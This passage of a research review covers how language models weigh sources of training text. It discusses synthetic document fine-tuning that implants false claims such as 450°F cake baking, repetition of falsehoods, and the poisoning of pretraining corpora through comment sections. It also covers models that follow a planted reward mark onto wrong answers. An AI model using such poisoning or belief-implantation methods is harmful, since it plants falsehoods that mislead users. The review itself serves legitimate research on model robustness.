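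Pretraining appears to have already taught models to favor some kinds of sources over others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave each of 1,000 invented people five biographies in one style and five in another style with conflicting facts. After training on both, Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper-style facts more probability than the novel-style facts 63.9% of the time, and more than the social-media facts 60.7% of the time. It favored facts from correctly spelled text over facts from poorly spelled text 59.5% of the time. The model still favored newspaper-style facts over novel-style facts when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it was not just matching styles.

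Li and colleagues think such preferences reflect how often texts in each style agree with the rest of the training data. They tested this by adding biographies in a neutral style that agreed with one version or the other. The preference for newspapers vanished when the additions agreed with newspapers and novels equally often, and reversed when they agreed with novels nine times as often. Invented newspaper names acquired a record in the same way, as did two groups of volumes from a single newspaper, those numbered above 1,000 and those numbered below. The name's position mattered, as it had with the random tags. The model's activations separated the two groups of newspapers when the name came at the start of the biography, but not when it came at the end.

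In all these experiments, a source's record is its agreement with other training text. A source that repeats a popular error would therefore earn a better record than a lone accurate witness. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the same worry about conspiracy theories, which can look well supported if enough documents agree. Each source in these experiments is also right at a fixed rate, whatever the subject. The experiments therefore test whether a model can learn a track record, but not whether it would learn more from a usually unreliable source when that source describes the one event it was well placed to see.

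### Prestige without a record

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F.

A language model starts from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each type, then writes the documents and revises them once. The main runs used 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

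The trained models used many of the false claims in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also continued to treat most of the claims as true when a prompt warned that they had just been fine-tuned on something false. They more readily rejected claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

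Slocum and colleagues then tested whether it mattered who seemed to be making the claim. They made three altered copies of the finished corpus. One replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, another used believable invented ones, and the third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. None of these changes affected how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

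Other revisions had a larger effect. The researchers started with a poor set of documents. In one version they fixed contradictions with the invented world, and in another they stated the claim more directly. Both changes raised belief substantially. Making the documents look more realistic did much less, even though the originals had obvious flaws such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders.

### Why the tags mattered and the names did not

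The model could learn how reliable each random tag was during fine-tuning, because statements with one tag repeatedly matched the answers and statements with the other contradicted them. In the synthetic documents, real and invented institutions all asserted the same claim, and nothing in the corpus showed whether any of them was right. The model would have learned a famous university's reputation in pretraining, but nothing in the corpus linked that reputation to how far to believe claims about cakes.

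Disagreement creates a source's record, but it does not have to continue for that record to affect what a model learns. Stage 2 of the tag experiment contained no conflicting definitions, and the effect still appeared because stage 1 had already set the two sources apart. The synthetic corpus had no such earlier stage. Its documents contradicted what the model had learned about cakes in pretraining, which might have allowed a source's credibility to make a difference, but they never contradicted one another.

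The credibility test may also have used too many documents to reveal an effect. Suppose a reader puts the odds against a claim at a million to one, and gives each document from a credible source a likelihood ratio of 3 and each anonymous one a ratio of 1.1. If the reader treats the documents as independent, they reach even odds after 13 credible documents or 145 anonymous ones. After 40,000 of either kind, they are almost certain, so the difference no longer shows. A reader who knew that one program had written all the documents would count them as roughly one. Language models need far more text. Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and was already high at 10,000 for the more plausible claims. Repeating the credibility test with 2,000 documents would show whether a source's prestige speeds up learning without changing the final level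 of belief.

Finally, Krasheninnikov and colleagues could detect a small difference because they averaged over 20 runs, while Slocum and colleagues were looking for strong effects. The formality preferences were around 60%, where 50% would mean no preference, which suggests that a reputation from pretraining has a small influence when sources conflict.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, come close to combining the two methods. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false claims, putting each claim in a "facts" field before its document, so the field had an excellent record of predicting what followed. They then put new false claims in the field and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. The rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86%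 after 10,000. This is not implicit meta-learning in the sense above, because the model reads the new claim in its prompt instead of learning it into its weights. But the result shows that a label with a strong record can make a model accept claims it would otherwise have attributed to somebody else. The model accepted the claims less deeply than with ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, and abandoned them more often when a user pushed back.

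### Repetition of falsehoods

When nothing distinguishes good sources from bad, what a model learns depends largely on how often it sees each claim. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on true and false statements about 52 facts. The false statements were plausible, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. Both true and false statements came in several styles, from forum posts to academic prose, so style did not reveal which were true.

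| Share of false statements in training | Share of false answers afterward |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The share of ambiguous answers usually stayed between 25% and 35%, so the models mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones rather than becoming more hesitant. The change tended to come in jumps. With only false statements, a visible shift appeared after roughly 100,000 tokens, or about 2,000 per fact.

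When true and false versions appeared equally often, between a third and a half of the answers were still correct, so earlier knowledge gave the truth at most a modest advantage. The test was severe because the training text contained only the tested facts. An ordinary corpus would dilute the falsehoods and might include other material that conflicts with them.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which knowledge is easiest to overwrite. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialized ones. Slocum and colleagues found that claims the original model considered improbable were harder to implant, and that its initial probabilities explained about 60% of the variation on most measures. The difference may be due to the falsehoods used, since replacing Paris with Marseille is much less disruptive than replacing an inverse square law with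 an inverse cube law.

Krestnikov's math experiments showed that training did not filter out a consistent false rule, and he found the same with natural text. He trained small models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Given a true paragraph and its altered copy, the models preferred the true one only 46% to 49% of the time. Unlike Churina and colleagues' models, his had learned nothing about France before training on this corpus.

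Repetition also affects models when it occurs inside a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that it can reverse a preference for credible sources.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Most of these experiments measure learning by asking the model about the claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, tested whether a model's answers predict its decisions. They trained eight models on false statements about capitals, with 1,000 statements per country, and compared them with models trained on matching true statements.

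In their game, a board shows eight cities. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. The model never sees the whole board. The program always follows the same rule, so differences in its choices must come from the model's answers.

When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, false training raised the share of boards on which the program chose the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The program can correct a single wrong answer, which hides some of the effect of false training, but the gap also appears in answers to single questions. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favored the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on the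 truth.

False training could also lead to wrong cities other than the false capital. One model, Gemma 2 9B, chose the right city on 88.1% of boards after true training and 61.7% after false training. The false capital accounted for less than half of that drop. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the program can end up choosing a third city.

This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that implanted claims spread into related tasks. The variety of the training text probably explains the difference. In their experiments, more varied documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved indirect uses of the claim. Berglund and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to act like chatbots described in the training text. Training on one repeated description of each chatbot gave at most 6% accuracy, barely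 above the untrained model's 2%, while paraphrases raised GPT-3's accuracy to 17%. A claim that many different documents mention in passing may therefore influence a model's behavior more than a slogan repeated a thousand times, even if both produce the same answer to a direct question.

Training on the truth afterward did not always repair the decisions. In one study, where false statements had replaced the true ones, corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program chose it on only 10.8% of boards (chance is 12.5%). With models that had never seen the false statements, the program chose correctly on 88.4% of boards after the same correction. The failing models' yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative rather than favoring the false capital, which the program chose on only 25 of 825 boards. When the false statements had appeared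 alongside true ones, which is closer to a real corpus, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

### False posts in ordinary training text

Repeated claims can easily get into a pretraining corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined comment sections and other public discussion pages, where anyone can add text to somebody else's website. They developed a way to estimate how much planted text survives web crawling and data cleaning, and concluded that such attacks are feasible. They did not test whether a model would treat the text as true. If a model tracked sources by web address, a stranger's comment could benefit from the record of the site that hosts it.

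Labels can also influence a model where they seem harmless. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) concerns fine-tuning on questions with correct answers and added annotations of varying reliability. According to its subtitle, reliable metadata "can silently control model behavior".

Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation for their second experiment. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had in fact taken some kind of legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers mixed 100 passages based on the posts into neutral background text and trained a Qwen3.5 model on the result. The passages made up 1.76% of the tokens.

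When asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, the models reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. The count was 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts, and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text alone. Only seven of the 15 false answers included the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a fact-checker who searched for 183 would have missed most of the false answers.

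To separate the effect of the count from that of the description, the researchers wrote passages that combined either count with either description. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of answers when they gave the correct count of 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that described the charges correctly never led to such claims, even with the inflated count. The models had learned the relationship between the people and the fires separately from the count.

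As training on the original posts continued, the models gave the exact number, 183, less often but kept making errors that depended on it. When asked how many people had been charged, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 of 48 at the end. The researchers checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true count, and wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Neutral training also ended with 68 wrong results, so the posts explain only part of the error, but training on the corrected posts reduced the total to 48.

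## Whether models keep a record of where information came from

In the tag experiments, every claim came with a source tag, and the model could learn how reliable each source was. Ordinary pretraining data contains less information about sources, because developers usually keep only the text of web pages and discard the addresses. Keeping the addresses might help a model learn, but it wouldn't necessarily enable the model to name the document a particular fact came from.

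### Training with the web address attached

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line giving its web domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model receives this line as input, but the loss covers only the document, so the model isn't trained to predict the domain. The last 10% of training uses plain documents, to prepare the model for prompts that don't name a domain.

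Models need that last stage to do well when prompts name no domain. On such prompts, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 50.3% across ten benchmarks without it, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training and 56.7% after MeCo. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to match the average that MeCo reached with 160 billion. Gao and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but they found gains at four model sizes and on three corpora.

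Naming a domain at test time also affects the model's output. On a set of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. Starting from Wikipedia's address made its writing less toxic. This also worked on an ordinary model, but less well.

Using an invented address for each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com, raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2%. No training document came from factquizmaster.com, so the model can't have learned that the site was accurate. It must be responding to the words in the address, or to the address's resemblance to real ones.

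### Faster learning is not calibrated trust

Gao and colleagues also trained a model with every domain replaced by a random string, and the average was still 56.7%. Documents from the same site need to share a label, but it can be meaningless. Short topic descriptions, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well at 56.6%, although they don't identify a source.

The researchers suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or that the labels may just help it organize the corpus without it learning which groups are good. The topic result fits the second explanation better. The random strings don't rule out the first, since a model can learn how useful the sources with a meaningless tag tend to be.

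Either way, faster learning is not evidence of calibrated trust, meaning that the model gives a source's claims about as much weight as the source's accuracy warrants. Knowing that a page comes from 4chan helps a model predict slang even if the model hasn't learned how often the posts there are false. Average benchmark scores don't measure calibrated trust, so researchers would have to test for it by giving domains known accuracy records and conflicting claims, as Berglund and colleagues did with TechNews and BusinessNews.

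A model can also rely heavily on a label without judging it. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* describes models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. When the researchers moved the mark to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, though they answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly without a mark. It is reasonable to rely heavily on a mark that has been right thousands of times, but one of the models also chose wrong answers 80% to 98% of the time when they carried labels with no such record, such as star ratings and "Quality: High". An instruction to ignore the annotations made almost no difference.

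### Which labels help, and when they hurt

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) attached full web addresses, rather than just domains, to the training documents. Their model needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion without them. Two kinds of coarse label gave no such speedup. One was a quality score rounded to a whole number, and the other was one of 576 combinations of topic and format. The topic labels could still steer the finished model.

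Finer labels do speed up training. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, replaced the rounded scores with two-digit ones and the fixed topics with free-form descriptions. The finer scores helped about as much as addresses did, and the descriptions about half as much. They also tested parts of the address separately. The benchmark average was 46.7% with no label, 46.9% with only the path after the domain, 47.2% with only the domain, and 47.7% with the whole address. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the path, which often summarizes the page and has little to do with who wrote it.

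These gains are small and depend on the test. In the first of these two studies, Fan and colleagues found almost no benefit unless the prompt included worked examples. They also did not reproduce MeCo's advantage, perhaps because they used different data and evaluation software.

An experiment with artificial languages suggests why the length of the prompt matters. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from 32 grammars, each defined by five either-or choices. Half of the training sentences came with labels for some or all of these choices, and the rest had blanks instead. They then gave the models the beginnings of unlabeled sentences and counted how many the models completed grammatically.

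| Labels during training | After 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One of the five choices | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three of the five | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Average loss on unlabeled text, the usual measure, was about the same for all the models and would not have revealed this. Probes suggested a cause. After five tokens, they identified the grammar no better than chance from the activations of models trained with three or five labels. After 50 or 100 tokens, the difference between models largely disappeared.

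A model that often gets the label probably has less need to learn to infer it from the first few words. This is a drawback for testimony, because much of what a model reads is anonymous and short. The more favorable evidence from real text may not apply to such short passages. Probes in *Beyond URLs* were more accurate at identifying which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article when the models had been trained with addresses. Those probes used up to 100 tokens of each article, a length at which Higuchi and colleagues also found little harm.

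Developers have begun to use source labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose training documents were labeled with their content type, language, domain and source. Its developers first trained it to predict these labels as well as the text, but later left the labels out of the loss. In *MAPLE* (2026), keeping the origin of news articles helped modestly but consistently on questions whose answers depend on the country. There the label distinguishes between answers that are each right in some country, which is a different task from deciding which of two sources is wrong.

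### Citing from memory

MeCo teaches a model to go from a source to its text, but to cite, it must go from a fact to its source. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) used a training corpus of 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from shuffled copies, so it had only one correct source. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of each surname in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

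The researchers continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these documents and their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to fine-tune it to answer questions and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the other half. The model could cite only identifiers that existed, and the researchers scored its citations only when its answer was correct.

Putting the identifier once at the start or end of each document worked poorly. An identifier at the end follows the whole document, so the model may link it to the whole document rather than to the one fact a question is about. Repeating the identifier after every sentence let the model cite the right document first 47.3% of the time. A single identifier at the end worked reasonably well, though, when the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. Shuffled copies of each document were also important. Scattering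 copies of a fact across other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried this with real documents, identified by their titles. Adding titles to the training text, which they call passive indexing, helped little. They then generated questions and answers to train the model to go from title to fact and from fact to title. This active indexing added about seven times as much text as the original corpus. The table gives the share of correct citations for a model with seven billion parameters.

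| Questions about | No indexing | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Repeating the documents more often did not replace practice at citing them. When Huang and colleagues trained for longer on the passively indexed documents, the model got better at naming a title after reading the whole document (from 27% to 75%) but worse at naming the title behind its own answer (from 7.8% to 6.0%). The model had associated the title with the document's wording more than with the facts in it.

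### A remembered source or a plausible guess

In the first column of that table, the model cited Wikipedia articles correctly 20% of the time with no indexing. This figure may overstate how well the model remembers its sources, because Wikipedia titles are mostly names of people and things, and a model that knows the answer can often guess the title. The Wikipedia test also accepted any article that supported the claim, while the other two tests accepted only one document. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, answered 93% of the questions about scientific papers correctly, but none of its citations matched.

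To tell memory from guessing, Khalifa and colleagues replaced their surname codes with random eight-digit numbers unrelated to the content. A model asked about Lora Johnston might guess a code containing "joh", but it can reliably produce 53476421 only if training has linked that number to the fact. The model gave the right number 39.8% of the time, so most of its success with the surname codes probably came from memory too.

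With real titles, Huang and colleagues used a weaker control. For each invented document, they ranked all 6,822 titles by how closely their meaning matched the question and answer. The model cited the right title 56% of the time when it was among the closest matches, and 40% of the time when hundreds of other titles typically matched better. Clues therefore helped the model, but it didn't depend on them. A similarity score can miss clues, though, so random numbers are a better test.

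Even when a model recalls a document's identifier, that shows only that it linked a fact with the document. In Khalifa and colleagues' corpus, the model could have learned the fact only from that document. On the web, many pages may state the same fact, so correctly citing one doesn't establish that the model learned it there.

When a prompt includes a document, a model that answers "Paris" may have relied on the document or on knowledge stored in its weights. If it says afterward that it used the document, that report might draw on a record made while answering, or only on a later check that the document contains the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these explanations by editing what four models had stored while answering.

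Deleting or replacing the stored document after the answer never changed which source a model reported. The researchers also took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored activations for the question and answer from one run into the other. The report always changed to match the run they copied from, even though the document in the prompt stayed the same. So within a conversation, a model can keep a trace of how it reached an answer, though the trace may record that a supporting document was available rather than that the model used it. The researchers included only runs in which the original report was as expected, so these figures don't measure how accurate such reports usually are.

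### A trace of when, without a trace of where

Training may also leave a trace of when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on six sets of facts, one after another. Each set was about different famous people, whose names the researchers had replaced with random strings. They asked the model about the strings and averaged its activations for each set. The six averages lined up in the order of training along one direction in activation space.

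A linear probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the probe's training data. In a version with two sets, the researchers fine-tuned the model to name the set a person belonged to, and the model was right about 80% of the time for new people. The names were random, so the model could not have guessed the set from the name here either.

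The trace mostly reflects how recently the model saw the material. Training again on an old set moved it to the recent end of the line, and longer training on a set moved it in the same direction. Thirty more passes through all the data in mixed order reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. Differences in activation size or model confidence did not explain the effect.

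The trace was much weaker for individual training examples. When every person appeared in both sets but with different questions, probes identified which set a question came from only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training they couldn't identify it at all. The experiments used small models and artificial facts, and the researchers don't know whether models use this information without extra fine-tuning.

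How recently a model learned something could indicate its source if all of that source's texts appeared together in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a model might in principle use recency to recognize beliefs implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning. But ordinary pretraining mixes sources, so recency would seldom identify one. In the study of random tags, which Krasheninnikov also led, a linear probe on the standard word order found no trace of the tag.

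### Tracing answers from outside the model

Researchers can also search the training data directly. According to *NanoKnow* (2026), it is still an open question where in the pretraining data a model learned a given fact. Tools such as OLMoTrace look for wording that an answer shares with training documents, and even ordinary keyword search does this well. A match shows only that the model could have learned from that document.

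To measure the effect of one document on a model, researchers need a second model trained without it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The original model had trained on the same data, except for the passages that the inserted documents replaced.

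Training on a new document once made its tokens about 2% more probable on average. This effect varied so much that the main test, even with the original model for comparison, identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents when set to flag 1% of the others by mistake. Combining evidence from 13 pairs was usually enough to detect that training had included a collection. Held-out scientific papers also became about 4% more probable because training had included related papers, so it is hard to attribute what the model learned to any one document. By the end of this stage, the effect of documents inserted early had shrunk to at most 21% of its peak.

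In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced knowledge in the larger OLMo 2 models from the training data through the activations to the answers. Because the training corpus is public, they could write some questions from passages in it and others about events after the models' release. For subjects that are rare in the corpus, a probe of the activations scored 84%, while the models' answers scored 54%. The probe was trained for its task, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model can store a fact but fail to state it. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the fact was missing from the training data.

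Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers. They conclude that models judge reliably when the material was in training, but no better than chance when it is new. The table compares questions from academic papers in the corpus with questions about later news.

| Model size | Papers: correct answers | Papers: correct self-judgments | News: correct answers | News: correct self-judgments |
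|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 76% | 28% | 34% | 61% |
| 13 billion | 80% | 63% | 38% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 84% | 44% | 55% |

The evidence for reliable self-judgment is weaker than it looks. The largest model would have scored 83% on the papers by approving every answer, so its 84% is little evidence that it could tell right answers from wrong ones. The smallest model's scores are close to the 24% and 66% it would have earned by rejecting every answer. The news questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers had removed any that one of the models could answer without multiple-choice options.

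## How models track what a character could have seen

Suppose a story says that Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. What does Noor believe is in the pitcher? Psychologists call this a false-belief task and use it to test theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. To answer "oat milk", a reader has to follow what happens to the milk, notice that Noor missed the swap, conclude that her belief did not change, and report that belief instead of what is really in the pitcher.

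Noor is a witness with a limited vantage point. If she told a customer that the pitcher held oat milk, she would be sincere and competent but wrong. The task is easier than judging her testimony in real life, because a reliable narrator has already told the reader what happened and who saw it.

### Old failures and current scores

Models have improved so quickly on these tasks that a result means little without its date. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early dispute. Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on forty newly written false-belief tasks and found it solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman then showed in 2023 that small changes to such tasks made GPT-3.5 fail. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn,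 but GPT-3.5 still predicted that the character would expect chocolate.

Recent models do much better. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a task that Susan Birch and Paul Bloom designed to measure the "curse of knowledge", people's difficulty setting aside what they know when reasoning about someone who knows less. In every condition, GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the place where the character would expect the object and 0% to its true location. GPT-4o's answers on the same task were inconsistent.

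Some small models can now track what a character saw in simple stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models on stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. Three models with 3 billion parameters failed or were unreliable, often because they favored the last color mentioned. Three models with 7 billion parameters gave the right answer whichever painter came last, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

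Models have done worse on harder stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who searched for stories that models would get wrong. On those stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 0%. These figures don't estimate how often current models go wrong, because both models are now old and the search selected for failures. Adults also sometimes fail altered versions of the tasks.

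A model can also answer correctly while misunderstanding other parts of the story. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo-2 13B could report where an object was and where the character with the false belief thought it was, but struggled to say who had originally moved it or what the other character believed. This is odd, since the characters' beliefs differ only because one of them moved the object while the other was away.

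### Reading a character's belief from activations

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for a representation of the character's belief inside the model. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement about the pitcher, and labeled each statement separately for whether it was true and whether Noor believed it.

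| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

With this design, a probe that could read only which milk the statement named, or only whether Noor saw the swap, would do no better than chance on the last column. A linear probe can predict Noor's belief only if the model's activations already combine the two pieces of information.

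Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads, in all but the earliest layers, could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the character believed it, but those on one group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads encoded both the statement's truth and the character's belief.

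They then pushed the activations of the most informative heads in a chosen direction while the model answered a multiple-choice question about the character's belief, to see whether its answers would change. The table shows the share of correct answers and the share of stories for which the model was right in both versions.

| Direction of the push | Mistral: character saw | Mistral: did not see | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: character saw | DeepSeek: did not see | DeepSeek: both |
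|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| "The character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| "The character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Before the intervention, Mistral's errors came mostly from reporting the truth when the character didn't know it. Pushing the model toward the character's belief alone had no effect, perhaps because the signal for the truth was much stronger. Pushing it in the direction that separated the character's belief from the truth doubled its accuracy on false beliefs. This also nearly doubled the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly, so the model had not simply switched to always naming the original milk.

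The evidence from DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat is much weaker. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right stayed about the same, so the intervention mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

The directions also had some effect on related tasks. When Zhu and colleagues applied the directions from the belief task to questions about what a character would do next, Mistral's accuracy in false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%. When the model had to infer a belief from the character's actions, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 22% to 38%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. This task is closest to reading testimony, because the story leaves out whether the character saw the event. GPT-4 also did poorly on it at the time, getting 53% of the false beliefs right, compared with 98% when the story said what the character had seen.

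### One story, three lookbacks

Probes can find a belief without showing how the model worked it out. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". If asked what she believes the bottle contains, it should answer "unknown", unless the story says that she could see Bob.

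The central mechanism is called a lookback. One copy of a label stays at an earlier token, next to information that may be useful later (the payload). Another copy reaches a later token, and attention uses the match between the two to fetch the payload. The model reads the story before the question, so it can't know which facts it will need, and labeling them lets it postpone the choice until it reads the question.

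The labels record order, with Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are each second. The model then needs two lookbacks to answer the question about Carla's cup.

1. In the binding lookback, the model has placed copies of the labels "second character" and "second object" at the word "coffee", along with that word's own label, "second drink". The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels reach the final token of the prompt. Attention matches the pair and brings back the label "second drink".
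2. In the answer lookback, the model uses "second drink" to find the token with that label, and brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by copying activations from one story into another. In the clearest test, which concerns the answer lookback, they wrote another story in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, and Bob came second. They then copied the activations at the final token of that story into the final token of the original one.

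If those activations contained the answer itself, the model should now output "tea". If they contained only the label "first drink", it should output "beer", the first drink in the original story. When the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. When they copied activations from after layer 56, it output "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore used a label in the earlier layers and replaced it with the answer somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

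To test the binding lookback, they reversed the two sentences of the story without changing any names or drinks. "Beer" was now the second drink, and its activations carried the labels of the second character and object. Copying the activations for both drinks into the original story should therefore make the model answer "beer" when asked about Carla's cup. It did so most reliably in layers 33 to 38.

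The researchers also traced the labels back to the characters and objects by swapping the order labels at the tokens for Bob, Carla and their containers. The model's answer stayed the same, as expected if the swap changed both copies of the labels so that they still matched. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only one copy changed, the model gave the other drink. This effect appeared in layers 20 to 34.

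### What changes when Bob can see Carla

Some of the stories add two sentences saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his. The model should now answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates another label at the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses it to fetch information about the observed character. They call this the visibility lookback.

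Researchers tested how a model tracks what a character could have seen by copying activations from a story in which the character could see into one in which the character could not. In layers 10 to 23, replacing the activations at the sentence about whether the character could see was enough to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, replacing them at the question and answer was enough. In layers 24 to 31, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. This is what one would expect if the model matched information from the two places during those layers.

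| What the activations contain | Tokens | Layers in Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Label for who can see whom | Visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| Matching halves of the visibility label | Visibility sentence, question and answer | 24–31 |
| Information from the visibility lookback | Question and answer | After 31 |
| Order of characters and objects | Characters and objects | 20–34 |
| Character and object labels joined to a drink | Drinks | 33–38 |
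| Which drink is the answer, as a label | Final token | 34–52 |
| The answer itself | Final token | After 56 |

Prakash and colleagues think the visibility lookback fetches the observed character's order label, which the model could then use to find the right drink, but this is still unclear. The effect weakened when they stopped the visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, which fits their idea. With only two characters, though, a label meaning "Carla" has the same effect as one meaning "the other person". Testing a story with a third character could distinguish the two.

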